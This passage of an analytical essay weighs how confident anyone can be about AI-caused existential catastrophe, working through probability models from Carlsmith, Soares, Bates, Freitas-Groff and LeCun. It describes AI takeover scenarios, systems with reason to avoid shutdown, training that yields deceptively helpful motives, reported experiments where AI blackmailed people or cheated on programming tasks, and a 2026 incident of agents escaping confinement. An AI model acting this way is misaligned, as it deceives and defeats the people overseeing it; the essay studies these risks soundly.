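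Fridman objected that there is a big leap from an AI doing something unintended to killing billions of people. Yampolskiy answered that the damage grows with the system's abilities, so the failure of a system that can affect all of humanity could hurt all of humanity. This explains why one error might be fatal, but it doesn't show that nearly every serious error would be. People could recover from many non-fatal errors. Koçak and colleagues found that Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree mainly about whether people could recover from serious errors and how fast AI will improve. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do today.

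Humanity could also lose control without going extinct. Yampolskiy describes futures in which people stay alive but no longer make the decisions, like animals in a zoo. This could well count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently lost its prospects. His case is therefore stronger for existential catastrophe than for the claim people usually attribute to him, that everyone will die.

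### Many ways to fail

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, makes an argument that doesn't depend on risk building up over a century. He posted it under his forum name, So8res (2022), as *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, where "disjunctive" means that any one of several failures would be enough. People kept asking how he could be so confident that humanity would hit the narrow target of catastrophe, and he wrote the post to argue that survival is the narrow target.

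In Soares's simplified model, many things have to go right to avoid ruin. A leading organization needs a workable plan for using AI to keep the world safe, and enough time to carry it out without interference from rivals or governments. Researchers have to notice every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it, often without an AGI to study. The organization has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and stop its technology from leaking to less careful groups. Soares put the chance of ruin above 90 percent "in our lifetimes". That estimate covers only misalignment, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people want, and leaves out deliberate misuse.

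Rogero gives similar reasons for his 98 percent. He thinks making a superintelligence safe is much harder than landing on the Moon. Even if it is easier, he thinks the companies' plans don't make sense. If the plans are sound, he doubts the companies are competent enough to carry them out, and if some are, he expects the most reckless company to fail anyway. He says he is more than 90 percent sure of nearly all the main claims in his series, and that together they more than justify his conclusion.

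This kind of argument can produce near-certainty from steps that are individually quite uncertain. Suppose there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 75 percent chance of happening and each sufficient by itself. The chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.25⁵ = 0.99902

or 99.9 percent. Someone who accepts these numbers doesn't have to be 99.9 percent sure of any single route. She does have to be very sure that they are independent.

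Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of some shared factor that would cut the probability of every route from 75 to 20 percent. The total is then

0.95 × 0.99902 + 0.05 × (1 − 0.8⁵) = 0.983

The chance of survival has risen from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 58. The table shows how other assumptions change the result, including listing ten routes instead of five.

| Chance of the shared factor | Catastrophe, five routes | Catastrophe, ten routes |
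|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 99.89% |
| 5% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 96.6% | 98.9% |

With ten routes, even a 1 percent chance of the shared factor is enough to bring the total below 99.9 percent.

Soares sees this problem and names humanity's competence as the factor. If people turn out much better at handling AGI than he expects, many of his obstacles become easier at once. He accepts that listing more problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He considers that chance small, and cites the US government's response to COVID-19, when it banned private testing and told people not to use protective equipment. That is good evidence of incompetence in one crisis, but being 99.9 percent sure about the response to a different one would take much more. Soares also allows that his whole model may be wrong, and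 his figure of more than 90 percent is consistent with both concessions.

Another possible shared factor is that alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals people want it to have, may be easier than Soares thinks. He acknowledges that a good enough technical solution might make up for poor teamwork or a lack of international coordination. In that case, several items on his list aren't necessary for survival.

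Dependence between routes to catastrophe can also increase the danger. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that preventing one disaster can make another more likely. Restricting powerful AI to governments and trusted companies might keep it from terrorists, but it could also let a few people seize power. Suppose two routes to catastrophe each have a 50 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 75 percent, but if avoiding one always leads to the other, it is 100 percent. A pessimist who had shown that every precaution causes a new disaster would therefore have a very strong argument. The post doesn't claim that every precaution does. It recommends weighing the risks of control against those of wide distribution, and argues that neither extreme is likely to work well.

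In the comments on Soares's post, a reader called titotal pointed out that it leaves out a crucial step, in which an early rogue AI succeeds in defeating humanity. If that has a 99 percent chance of happening, the chance of catastrophe by this path can't exceed 99 percent, however many ways there are for AI to go rogue. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a very low bar. He cited the board game Go, where only about a year separated the first time an AI beat a professional and the last time a professional beat the best AI. Bensinger called this a strong hint rather than a proof, which seems right. Go has fixed rules, and a program can practice it millions of times on a computer, whereas an AI trying to take over the world would need factories, laboratories or human helpers.

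### Multiplying the premises of catastrophe

The same approach can produce a low probability of catastrophe if catastrophe, rather than survival, requires many things to happen. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the risk into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks such as science or persuasion, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help them.

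| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building a version that doesn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
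| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. Dropping the first premise gives about 8 percent, his estimate if building such AI becomes possible and affordable. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

Yudkowsky calls the typical mistake in such calculations the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", which Carlsmith also discusses. People may not fully imagine a world in which the earlier premises have come true. For example, if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions, it is probably harder to control than people had thought, so the next step should look more likely. Many people are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90 percent will get at most 53 percent with six premises and 35 percent with ten, whatever the premises are. The conclusion can also be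 true even if some premises are false, and Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for that.

Soares's list has the opposite problem, because a pessimist who gives every step toward survival at most a 50 percent chance will find survival very unlikely if the list is long.

Carlsmith tried to guard against this by restating the argument. With only three premises, he still got about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. When he asked what would have to happen for things to go well, he got about a 95 percent chance of avoiding it. He warned that this was a weak check because he was already used to his original numbers. He also pointed out that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better, and that some events really do require many things to happen.

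When he entered low and high estimates for every premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His chain would yield 99.9 percent only if the six probabilities averaged about 99.98 percent. Correcting a tendency to choose numbers that are too low could easily double or triple his estimate, but it couldn't by itself raise one premise from 40 to 99.98 percent.

Long chains can also give very low estimates. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 percent, and argued that we more likely than not live in a world where it is below 3 percent. But the overall risk also includes the less likely worlds. If there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 50 percent, the overall risk is 5.9 percent, even though the risk is probably 1 percent.

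In 2025 a blogger criticized *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book of that year, by estimating the odds at each of five stages on the way to catastrophe. The blogger put the chance that someone builds superintelligence at 90 percent, the chance that ordinary training makes it safe enough at 70 percent, and the chance that researchers solve alignment if training fails at 70 percent. If they failed too, the blogger saw a roughly even chance that an alarming accident would persuade people to stop in time, and an 80 percent chance that an AI that got past all these stages would be able to kill everyone. The blogger's overall estimate was 2.6 percent for extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI. The blogger noted that even if each stage had a 90 percent chance of going wrong, all five would go wrong only 59 percent of the time.

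A commenter objected that mistakes in the five estimates would be correlated. The multiplication is valid, because the blogger meant each probability to apply only if the earlier safeguards had failed. But the estimates may not fully account for those failures. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, alignment is probably a hard problem, and a 70 percent chance of solving it looks optimistic. Lowering that figure to 30 percent, with everything else unchanged, raises the overall risk from 2.6 to about 6 percent.

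The objection is a good reason not to be very confident in the 2.6 percent figure, but it doesn't support the book's near-certainty. The blogger considered near-certainty unreasonable in either direction, and 2.6 percent itself implies 97.4 percent confidence, or odds of about 37 to 1, that misaligned AI won't kill or disempower everyone.

### Is a good outcome a tiny target?

Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". An AI could have an enormous number of possible goals, and very few of them involve people living well. With most of the others, people would get in the AI's way or use resources it wants for something else. On this view, someone who knows nothing about which goals a superintelligence would have should expect a catastrophe.

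One AI safety researcher has defended high estimates by comparing activities that succeed by default with those that fail by default. Modern aviation succeeds by default, since a crash usually requires several things to go wrong at once. A new computer program fails by default, since fixing one bug still leaves others that can crash it. Similarly, if a company's head of security thinks its system is insecure, gaps in his understanding of the system make a break-in more likely. On this view, uncertainty can be a reason for pessimism, whereas the usual reply to people like Yampolskiy is that the future is too uncertain for anyone to be so pessimistic.

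The researcher is right that uncertainty isn't a reason for optimism. In February 2020 some people were about 90 percent sure that COVID-19 would be a disaster, and they were right, though they got many details wrong. But the researcher doesn't think ignorance supports near-certainty either, and shows how a pessimist might reasonably think, using numbers that aren't the researcher's own estimates. In the pessimist's model the chance of catastrophe is 99 percent, and allowing for pleasant surprises, such as faster safety research or strict regulation, lowers it to 90 percent.

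The researcher also argued that 90 percent isn't much harder to justify than 10 percent, given how rarely new technologies threaten everyone. The arithmetic supports this. Moving from 0.1 to 10 percent requires evidence that multiplies the odds by 111, while moving from 10 to 90 percent requires a factor of 81. But moving from 90 to 99.9 percent requires another factor of 111. Someone who has found enough evidence to take a strange idea seriously, and then enough to believe it, still needs about as much evidence as either of those steps took to become 99.9 percent sure.

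Counting possible outcomes can't supply that evidence, because the answer depends on how people divide them up.

| How someone divides the possibilities, treating each as equally likely | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1,000 possible goals, of which one lets people survive | 99.9% |
| Humanity survives or it doesn't | 50% |
| Any number of survivors from zero to ten billion | About 1 in 10 billion |

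A commenter in a debate about p(doom) used a version of the last row to show that treating outcomes as equally likely can make extinction look almost impossible. The commenter didn't consider this a good argument, and it isn't one, because there is no reason to think that every number of survivors is equally likely. The same objection applies to treating every goal as equally likely. Lottery tickets have equal chances because of how the organizers draw the winner, but AI developers don't choose goals by random draw.

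Training an AI system makes some goals much more likely than others. Suppose only one possible goal in a million is good, but training makes each good goal a million times as likely to emerge as each bad one. The odds of getting a good goal are then about even. The probability therefore depends on how strongly training favors good goals as well as on how rare they are.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a serious argument that developers can reward an AI only for how it behaves, and that many different goals could lead it to behave well during training. An AI might be helpful because it cares about people, because it likes playing a helpful assistant, or because helpfulness is the best way to avoid changes to its goals. If training favors these motives equally, it eliminates goals that immediately produce bad behavior but does not separate good goals from ones that become dangerous later.

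Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the same reasoning would make any kind act suspicious. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, and there may be more bad motives for sharing cookies than good ones, but nobody concludes that the coworker is probably a murderer. However, we know a lot about coworkers, and nobody has experience with a superintelligence. The example shows that counting motives is a bad method, but not that a superintelligence's motives would be good.

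They also dispute the book's comparison with evolution. Natural selection favored people who had many surviving children, yet people invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to depart from its training similarly. Barnett and his coauthors answer that evolution can change only the genome, which holds none of what a person learns in life. Training can adjust every number in an AI's network, so they think it resembles a person's upbringing more than evolution. For example, children raised in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will usually condemn it too.

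This is a good reason to doubt that training has almost no influence on an AI's goals. It is weaker evidence that the influence will last, since people sometimes abandon the values they grew up with, and a superintelligence would have options that no person has ever had. Reasonable people can hold a wide range of views on this dispute, but 99.9 percent confidence is not reasonable unless someone can show that training has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing good goals.

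A superintelligence could also care about people slightly, and might then leave them alive with a small share of the available resources. If that counts as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost most of its future, fewer outcomes count as good. But anyone who predicts that everyone will die also has to rule out this outcome.

### Will people get more than one try?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence is unusually dangerous because engineers can test their ideas and correct mistakes only until AI is strong enough to kill everyone. After that, their ideas have to work the first time. This is especially hard because a method that controls a weak system may stop working on a much stronger one.

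Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp divide. They have an interest in the question because they founded the AI company Mechanize, and they write that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which the systems can resist control in some situations but not others. People could then find and fix problems. They say this has already worked for language models, which became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and corrected it.

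That record shows that developers can improve the behavior of systems too weak to defeat them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, so it doesn't refute them. They reply with a story in which dragons wait until they are fully grown to turn on their owners, however slowly they grow. Barnett and his coauthors object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. Gradual progress gives people more time to learn, but learning the right things depends on dangerous goals showing up before the AI can act on them successfully.

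Barnett and his coauthors' main complaint is that the book's theory can't be tested. The book's evidence includes AI systems that blackmailed people in experiments, cheated on programming tasks or praised Hitler. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this behavior as a sign of alien motives, while Barnett and his coauthors call it recognizably human vice. One reader replied that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be just as dangerous, so showing that AI is like us wouldn't show that it is safe.

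Another reader defended arguments that go beyond current evidence, because some kinds of deception may appear only in very capable systems. That is a fair reply to anyone who takes good behavior today as proof of good behavior later, but it is a poor defense of 99.9 percent confidence. If we can't observe the danger in today's systems, we can't use them to confirm the theory either, so that confidence has to rest on reasoning alone.

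An incident in 2026 gives some support to both sides. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that thousands of AI agents had spent four months working together to break out of their confinement in the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. He saw it as confirming a 2012 paper that predicted such escapes, and asked what else people had failed to notice. The incident is evidence that AI can evade control for months, which makes it harder to rely on people catching every problem. But people did find out, and humanity survived, as Barnett and his coauthors would expect in a middle stage.

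The critical blogger thought that a larger accident would probably come before any successful takeover, and that people would respond strongly, as they did when they turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt both points. They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't make clumsy mistakes, and that governments often respond badly to warnings. The blogger has a good answer to the first doubt, which is that the careful AI would probably have less capable predecessors that could make those mistakes. It's much less clear that governments would then stop the whole field instead of restricting one product or company.

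Some readers who were worried still didn't share the book's confidence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a blog post also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is less sure than Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI's goals are independent of its abilities. He also suspects that practical bottlenecks would slow down an AI that tried to cover the Earth with self-replicating machines within days. He still wants governments to be much more cautious. The mathematician Timothy Gowers thought the book was better than he had expected. He says in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position, but he has agreed to advise a new AI safety institute because the stakes are so high.

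To be 99.9 percent sure of catastrophe once someone builds superintelligence, a person has to be at least that sure both that nothing will make it safe in time and that an unsafe superintelligence would succeed in ending humanity's prospects. The first claim implies that none of the possible routes to safety will work, including luck in training, methods that researchers develop on weaker systems and that still work on stronger ones, and a halt after a frightening accident. If they give each claim 99.9 percent, with the second conditional on the first, the probability of catastrophe is only 99.8 percent.

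She also has to be almost certain that her critics are wrong. The blogger's estimate of 2.6 percent rises to about 3 percent if superintelligence exists. If she is certain of catastrophe under her own view but gives the blogger's view a 1 percent chance of being right, her overall probability is 99.03 percent. To stay at 99.9 percent, she can give the blogger's view no more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance.

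## Can near-certainty of safety be defended?

People who are nearly certain that superintelligence won't end in catastrophe have one advantage over Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky. No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so a person might reasonably start out 99 percent sure that the next predicted one won't happen either. They could then reach 99.9 percent with a much less reliable argument than they would need if they started at 50 percent. Much depends on whether history justifies starting at 99 percent.

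### What a clean record is worth

Humanity has survived every technology it has invented, and many old warnings look silly now. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* from March 2024, LeCun recalls fears that electricity would kill everyone and that train passengers couldn't breathe above 50 kilometers an hour. He sees the fear of AI as another instinctive reaction to change.

Some of his other examples, such as the complaint that comic books made young people unwilling to work, had nothing to do with extinction. Some of today's warnings also come from people who helped invent the technology. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, said that humanity is "losing control" of AI (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). Uninformed people have raised false alarms before, but that is weak evidence against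 a warning like Bengio's.

The record of survival is better evidence, and the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, turns it into a probability. Assume that every threatening technology has the same unknown chance of causing a catastrophe, and that all values from 0 to 100 percent are equally likely before anyone looks at history. If humanity has survived n such technologies, the chance that the next one causes a catastrophe is

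1 / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule requires a count of technologies. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those that might have seemed capable of causing something like extinction. The fifty-year estimates imply about 81 inventions, or nine if similar ones count as a single case. Freitas-Groff started from a different assumption, the Jeffreys prior, which gives extra weight to risks near 0 and near 100 percent. For n inventions, it gives a risk of 1 / (2n + 2), roughly half of Laplace's answer.

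| Threatening technologies survived | Risk from the next one, Laplace | Risk from the next one, Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| 81 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 998 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 9,998 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Under Laplace's rule, a clean record of 81 inventions supports about 99 percent confidence in the next one. Supporting 99.9 percent confidence would take nearly a thousand clean cases, and supporting LeCun's ceiling of 0.01 percent risk would take nearly ten thousand.

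A defender of near-certainty could object that both rules start from an average risk of 50 percent, which seems absurdly high for extinction. Freitas-Groff agrees that the result should be more of an upper limit, since it leaves out other evidence, such as how long humans have survived. But someone who starts from a much lower risk gets most of her confidence from that assumption rather than from the record. If each of the 81 inventions had carried a 1 percent risk, humanity would have had a 44 percent chance of surviving them all.

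The answer also depends on which past cases are counted. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, and applying Laplace's rule to those years gives a 0.03 percent chance of extinction in the next hundred. Applying it only to the 81 years since people first built nuclear weapons gives 55 percent. Neither figure is a sensible forecast, because the first assumes the coming century is as risky as one in the Stone Age and the second ignores all evidence except 81 years of survival. There are no past cases of superintelligence, so for that the rule gives 50 percent.

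### Survivors always see a clean record

The clean record has the same weakness as the collider safety case, because only survivors can look back on it. Suppose there are 1,000 planets where each of 20 inventions has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and another 1,000 where the chance is 0.1 percent. About 122 civilizations survive in the first group and 980 in the second. All the survivors see a perfect record, even though those in the first group had only a 12 percent chance of surviving.

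People disagree about how much this weakens the record. Someone who treats herself as a random survivor from the 2,000 planets should conclude that she is eight times as likely to live on a safe one, so her clean record is still evidence of safety. But she would learn nothing from that record if she reasoned only from the fact that any observer must have survived. Freitas-Groff thinks this kind of selection affects estimates of natural risks more than estimates of recent, human-made ones.

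Disasters that leave survivors don't have this problem. If inventions often came close to killing everyone, some should have killed a third of humanity, and survivors could have recorded it. No invention has killed that many. This is evidence that technologies rarely cause catastrophes on that scale, but it comes from technologies that people operated, and a superintelligence could act on its own.

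### Which past cases resemble superintelligence?

Freitas-Groff also collected other reference classes, which are sets of past cases that someone might compare with superhuman AI. For each class, the table shows the implied chance of human extinction within fifty years.

| Comparison | Weighted average | Lowest and highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more capable species arrived | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |
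| Past inventions that might have seemed threatening | 3.9% | 0.6 to 6.3% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and medicines | 2.3% | Almost 0 to 58.5% |
| Accidents with existing AI systems, extrapolated | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |

The estimated chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes are combined. The averages run from about 0.03 to 4 percent, depending on the method. LeCun's upper bound is at the bottom of the wider range, and Yampolskiy's figure is far above the top.

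Someone who compares superintelligence with asteroids and other known threats can be 99.995 percent sure that humanity will survive, but only about 93 percent sure if she compares it with the arrival of a more capable species, which suggests a risk roughly 1,200 times as high. If she is unsure which comparison is right and takes a weighted average of the two, she can be 99.9 percent confident only if she gives the species comparison a weight of at most 1.4 percent. For 99.99 percent confidence, the limit is 0.07 percent.

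People who agree on the extinction record could still draw estimates from the species comparison that differ by a factor of 450, depending on which species they count. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out soon after humans arrived, so counting humans alone gives about 50 percent. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff found no sign that the other seven had caused any extinctions. Averaging over all eight gives 6.25 percent, and averaging over about 450 species of primate gives 0.11 percent.

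Freitas-Groff gives the species comparison the most weight and expects the figures for known threats to be too low for AI. An asteroid doesn't pursue anyone, and it is hard to kill every human by accident, but a system with goals could keep trying. The argument against the species comparison is that people will design superhuman AI, whereas mammoths had no influence on how humans turned out. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is strong enough to rule out the comparison it opposes almost completely, as 99.9 percent confidence would require.

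Those figures also cover only extinction. Freitas-Groff estimates that superhuman AI would take control of 5 to 60 percent of the resources people have now, and expects the full existential risk, including permanent loss of power, to fall between that range and the one for extinction. The classes therefore give even less support to near-certainty that no existential catastrophe of any kind will happen.

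### Spreading the uncertainty

The 1.6 percent risk in *Dissolving AI Risk* comes from a different method. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk how likely each of six steps toward catastrophe was, assuming someone invents AGI. The steps were similar to Carlsmith's premises. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7 percent.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each multiplying together one randomly chosen person's answer to each of the six questions. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3 percent, and about 5 percent gave a risk of 50 percent or more. The simple average stayed around 15 percent. The 1.6 percent figure is the geometric mean, which very low values pull down sharply.

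Low answers have such a strong effect because high ones can't cancel them. If four steps each have a 60 percent chance and the fifth has a 10 percent chance, the chance of all five happening is about 1.3 percent. Adding a sixth step with a 100 percent chance would not raise that figure.

A simpler model shows how this affects the overall risk. Suppose each of six steps has either a 30 or a 90 percent chance of happening, and we think the two values are equally likely.

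| | Geometric mean of the risk | Simple average of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each step's value is independent of the others | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| All six values are high together or low together | 2.0% | 26.6% |

Using the average chance of 60 percent for all six steps also gives an overall risk of 4.7 percent. Spreading out the uncertainty therefore leaves the average risk unchanged when the steps are independent, although it makes the typical world safer than the average. If the steps are linked, the average risk rises more than fivefold, while the geometric mean stays the same.

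The overall risk is the simple average, because it includes the dangerous worlds too. On Bates's numbers, that average allows about 85 percent confidence in safety. Even the 1.6 percent figure would support only 98.4 percent confidence, or odds of about 62 to 1. Bates doesn't treat a 1.6 percent risk as negligible, and points out that a donor would think hard about a bone marrow operation with that chance of death.

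The result holds only if catastrophe requires every step in the chain and the uncertainties are unrelated to one another. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle" if they are related, and they probably are, since a world where it is hard to give AI the right goals may also be one where AI is hard to contain. The model also assumes that only one AGI ever exists. If ten systems each carried an independent 1.6 percent risk, the total risk would be about 15 percent.

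### Why LeCun expects AI to be safe

In 2024, TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reported LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 percent. He argues from how he expects people to build AI, not from a calculation like these.

On the podcast, LeCun said that superintelligence will arrive gradually rather than in a single event. He said developers will first build systems about as smart as a cat or a parrot, then improve them and learn how to add guardrails as they go. Many groups will do this at once, he added, and if one group's AI goes rogue, others can use their well-behaved AI against it. Fridman objected that it mattered a great deal who got nuclear weapons first. LeCun replied that breakthroughs in AI spread too quickly for anyone to get far ahead, and noted that others had reproduced AlphaGo, a program that beat top Go players, within three months.

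The defense works only if the good systems don't share the rogue system's flaw. If most developers use similar methods, one undiscovered mistake could affect the good systems as well.

LeCun also rejects the idea that intelligent systems naturally want to take over. In *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 TIME interview, he says that the desire to dominate comes from evolution in social species, and that orangutans are smart without having it. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that AI will share human ambitions. But many people who worry about AI argue instead that a system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a system could harm people without wanting to dominate them, just as farmers can harm orangutans by clearing their forest.

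His main technical proposal is to build AI that chooses its outputs by pursuing fixed objectives, with guardrails that it can't violate. He thinks writing those guardrails is similar to writing laws for people, but people find loopholes in laws, so the comparison isn't entirely reassuring. The proposal also doesn't cover large language models, and he agreed on the podcast that they are not controllable. He considers them a dead end on the way to human-level AI, yet he told TIME that their success had surprised him. If there is a 5 percent chance that they lead to superintelligence anyway, the chance that such a system causes a catastrophe would have to be below 0.2 percent to keep the total risk under 0.01 percent.

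LeCun expects AI to become safe the way jet engines did. Nobody proved that turbojets were safe, but engineers refined them for decades until they could carry people across oceans. He accepts that there will be no proof for AI either and that some guardrails will fail. He calls it "ridiculous" to think that getting the guardrails slightly wrong would kill us, because people will correct them.

In a note on this comparison, TIME's editors pointed out that thousands of passengers died while engineers learned to make aviation safe. Engineers could learn from those crashes because everyone else survived them. LeCun's argument requires humanity to survive every serious AI failure too, and his ceiling of 0.01 percent allows almost no chance of an exception. Spread over a century, that total risk is about one in a million per year.

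LeCun's explanation of recent accidents also weakens his case. Forlini (October 2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He called incidents such as the Hugging Face hack "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the AI agents. He may well be right about the cause. But OpenAI, a leading developer, didn't prevent the hack, and LeCun says that many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity. A forecast has to allow for the mistakes real developers make, even if better engineers would have avoided them.

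LeCun also has to be almost certain that his fellow Turing Award winners are wrong. TechRadar gave Hinton's estimate as 10 percent and Bengio's as 20 percent. If LeCun thought there was a 1 percent chance that Bengio's figure was right, and was otherwise certain of safety, his overall risk estimate would be 0.2 percent, twenty times his ceiling of 0.01 percent. To stay within that ceiling, he can give Bengio's figure at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of being right. This limit is stricter than the 1 in 1,000 chance that someone 99.9 percent sure of catastrophe can give an optimistic critic.

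### Safe, or just not built yet?

Some people dismiss the danger because they doubt that anyone will build superintelligence. In the interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), Jordan, a machine learning pioneer, calls it "a science-fiction term" and finds none of the steps in Hinton's argument for it credible. If Jordan is right, superintelligence won't cause a catastrophe any time soon. But his reasons for doubting that it will exist don't support the claim that it would be safe.

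LeCun can't base his 0.01 percent on doubts that human-level AI will arrive. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day match humans in every domain, although he thinks this will take several conceptual breakthroughs. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he considered human-level AI possible within five to ten years. He expects people to remain in charge even of systems smarter than they are, saying "we will still be their boss". Since he gives no deadline for his 0.01 percent and is sure that such machines will come, he needs to be about 99.99 percent confident that they will be safe once they exist.

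Confidence in safety that depends on superintelligence arriving late also falls as the forecast period gets longer. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 1 percent chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already, and a 2 percent chance of quickly causing a catastrophe once it arrives.

| Years from now | Chance that someone has built it | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.10% |
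| 10 | 9.6% | 0.19% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.79% |
| 100 | 63% | 1.3% |

A skeptic might think that superintelligence has a 1 percent chance of arriving each year and that it probably wouldn't cause a catastrophe if it arrived. She could then be 99.9 percent sure of avoiding catastrophe for about five years, but not for ten. Skeptics have often been wrong about what AI couldn't do, so she might also be wrong about the 1 percent. If the yearly chance of arrival is really 5 percent, she can be that sure for only one year.

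## What should extreme confidence change in decisions about existential risk?

Someone deciding whether to support a precaution against superintelligence rarely needs to know whether the chance of catastrophe is 99 or 99.9 percent. She needs to know whether it is high enough to justify the cost. Let p be the probability of catastrophe without the precaution, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the precaution. If the precaution removes the risk completely, it is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or

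p > C / L

Suppose a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence would mean giving up 5 percent of what is at stake, because people would miss some of the technology's benefits. The halt is then worth it for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 5 percent. At 10 percent, people give up 5 percent of what is at stake to save 10 percent on average. At 99.9 percent, the halt saves much more, but the decision is the same. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent should oppose the halt, since it loses fifty times what it saves.

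Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two critics of the technology industry, made a similar point by asking whether people would board a plane if half of the engineers who made it saw a 10 percent chance of a crash (Manila Bulletin, *The dark side of AI*, 2023). Even if the other half saw no danger, the average estimate would be 5 percent. Axios also points out that almost nobody would accept a 10 percent risk from a plane or a drug. A passenger can refuse to board without knowing whether the real risk is 10 or 99.9 percent. But she loses only a trip, while people who give up superintelligence could lose much more, such as cures for diseases.

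Soares doesn't think the case for stopping depends on his own near-certainty. He told the podcaster Spencer Greenberg in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) that AI company leaders who put the chance of killing everyone at up to 25 percent are too optimistic. But he called it insane to build something with even a double-digit chance of killing everyone.

The threshold depends heavily on how much humanity would lose from a halt, which people also dispute. If a permanent halt would lose humanity half of its potential, the threshold is 50 percent, and people who put the risk at 10 percent should disagree about halting with people who put it at 99.9 percent. Soares expects a much smaller loss. He would let people keep using today's AI while governments monitored the specialized chips and huge data centers that companies need to train stronger systems. A halt might also fail. If it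 has only a 50 percent chance of working, the threshold doubles from 5 to 10 percent.

### Extra nines of safety

For people who are nearly sure of safety, each extra nine of confidence, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, makes a large difference to the expected number of deaths. The table shows this number for the 8.3 billion people alive today.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Compared with the row above |
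|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 830,000 | |
| 0.1% | 8.3 million | 10 times |
| 1% | 83 million | 10 times |
| 10% | 830 million | 10 times |
| 90% | 7.47 billion | 9 times |
| 99% | 8.22 billion | 1.1 times |
| 99.9% | 8.29 billion | 1.009 times |

These are averages, since in an extinction everyone dies and otherwise nobody does. Someone who goes from 99 to 99.9 percent confidence in safety should be willing to spend only a tenth as much on removing the risk, while the same increase in confidence in catastrophe should raise that amount by less than 1 percent.

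Even 99.9 percent confidence in safety isn't enough to dismiss the problem, because a 0.1 percent risk of extinction still means about 8 million expected deaths. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) calls Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent confidence in doom premature, but also says that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

### Desperate measures

Extreme confidence in catastrophe matters most when the precaution is itself very dangerous. Suppose a desperate measure would leave humanity a 5 percent chance of survival. For someone who is 99.9 percent sure of catastrophe without it, the measure would make survival fifty times more likely, and for someone who is 99 percent sure, five times more likely. For someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, it would cut the chance of survival from 90 to 5 percent.

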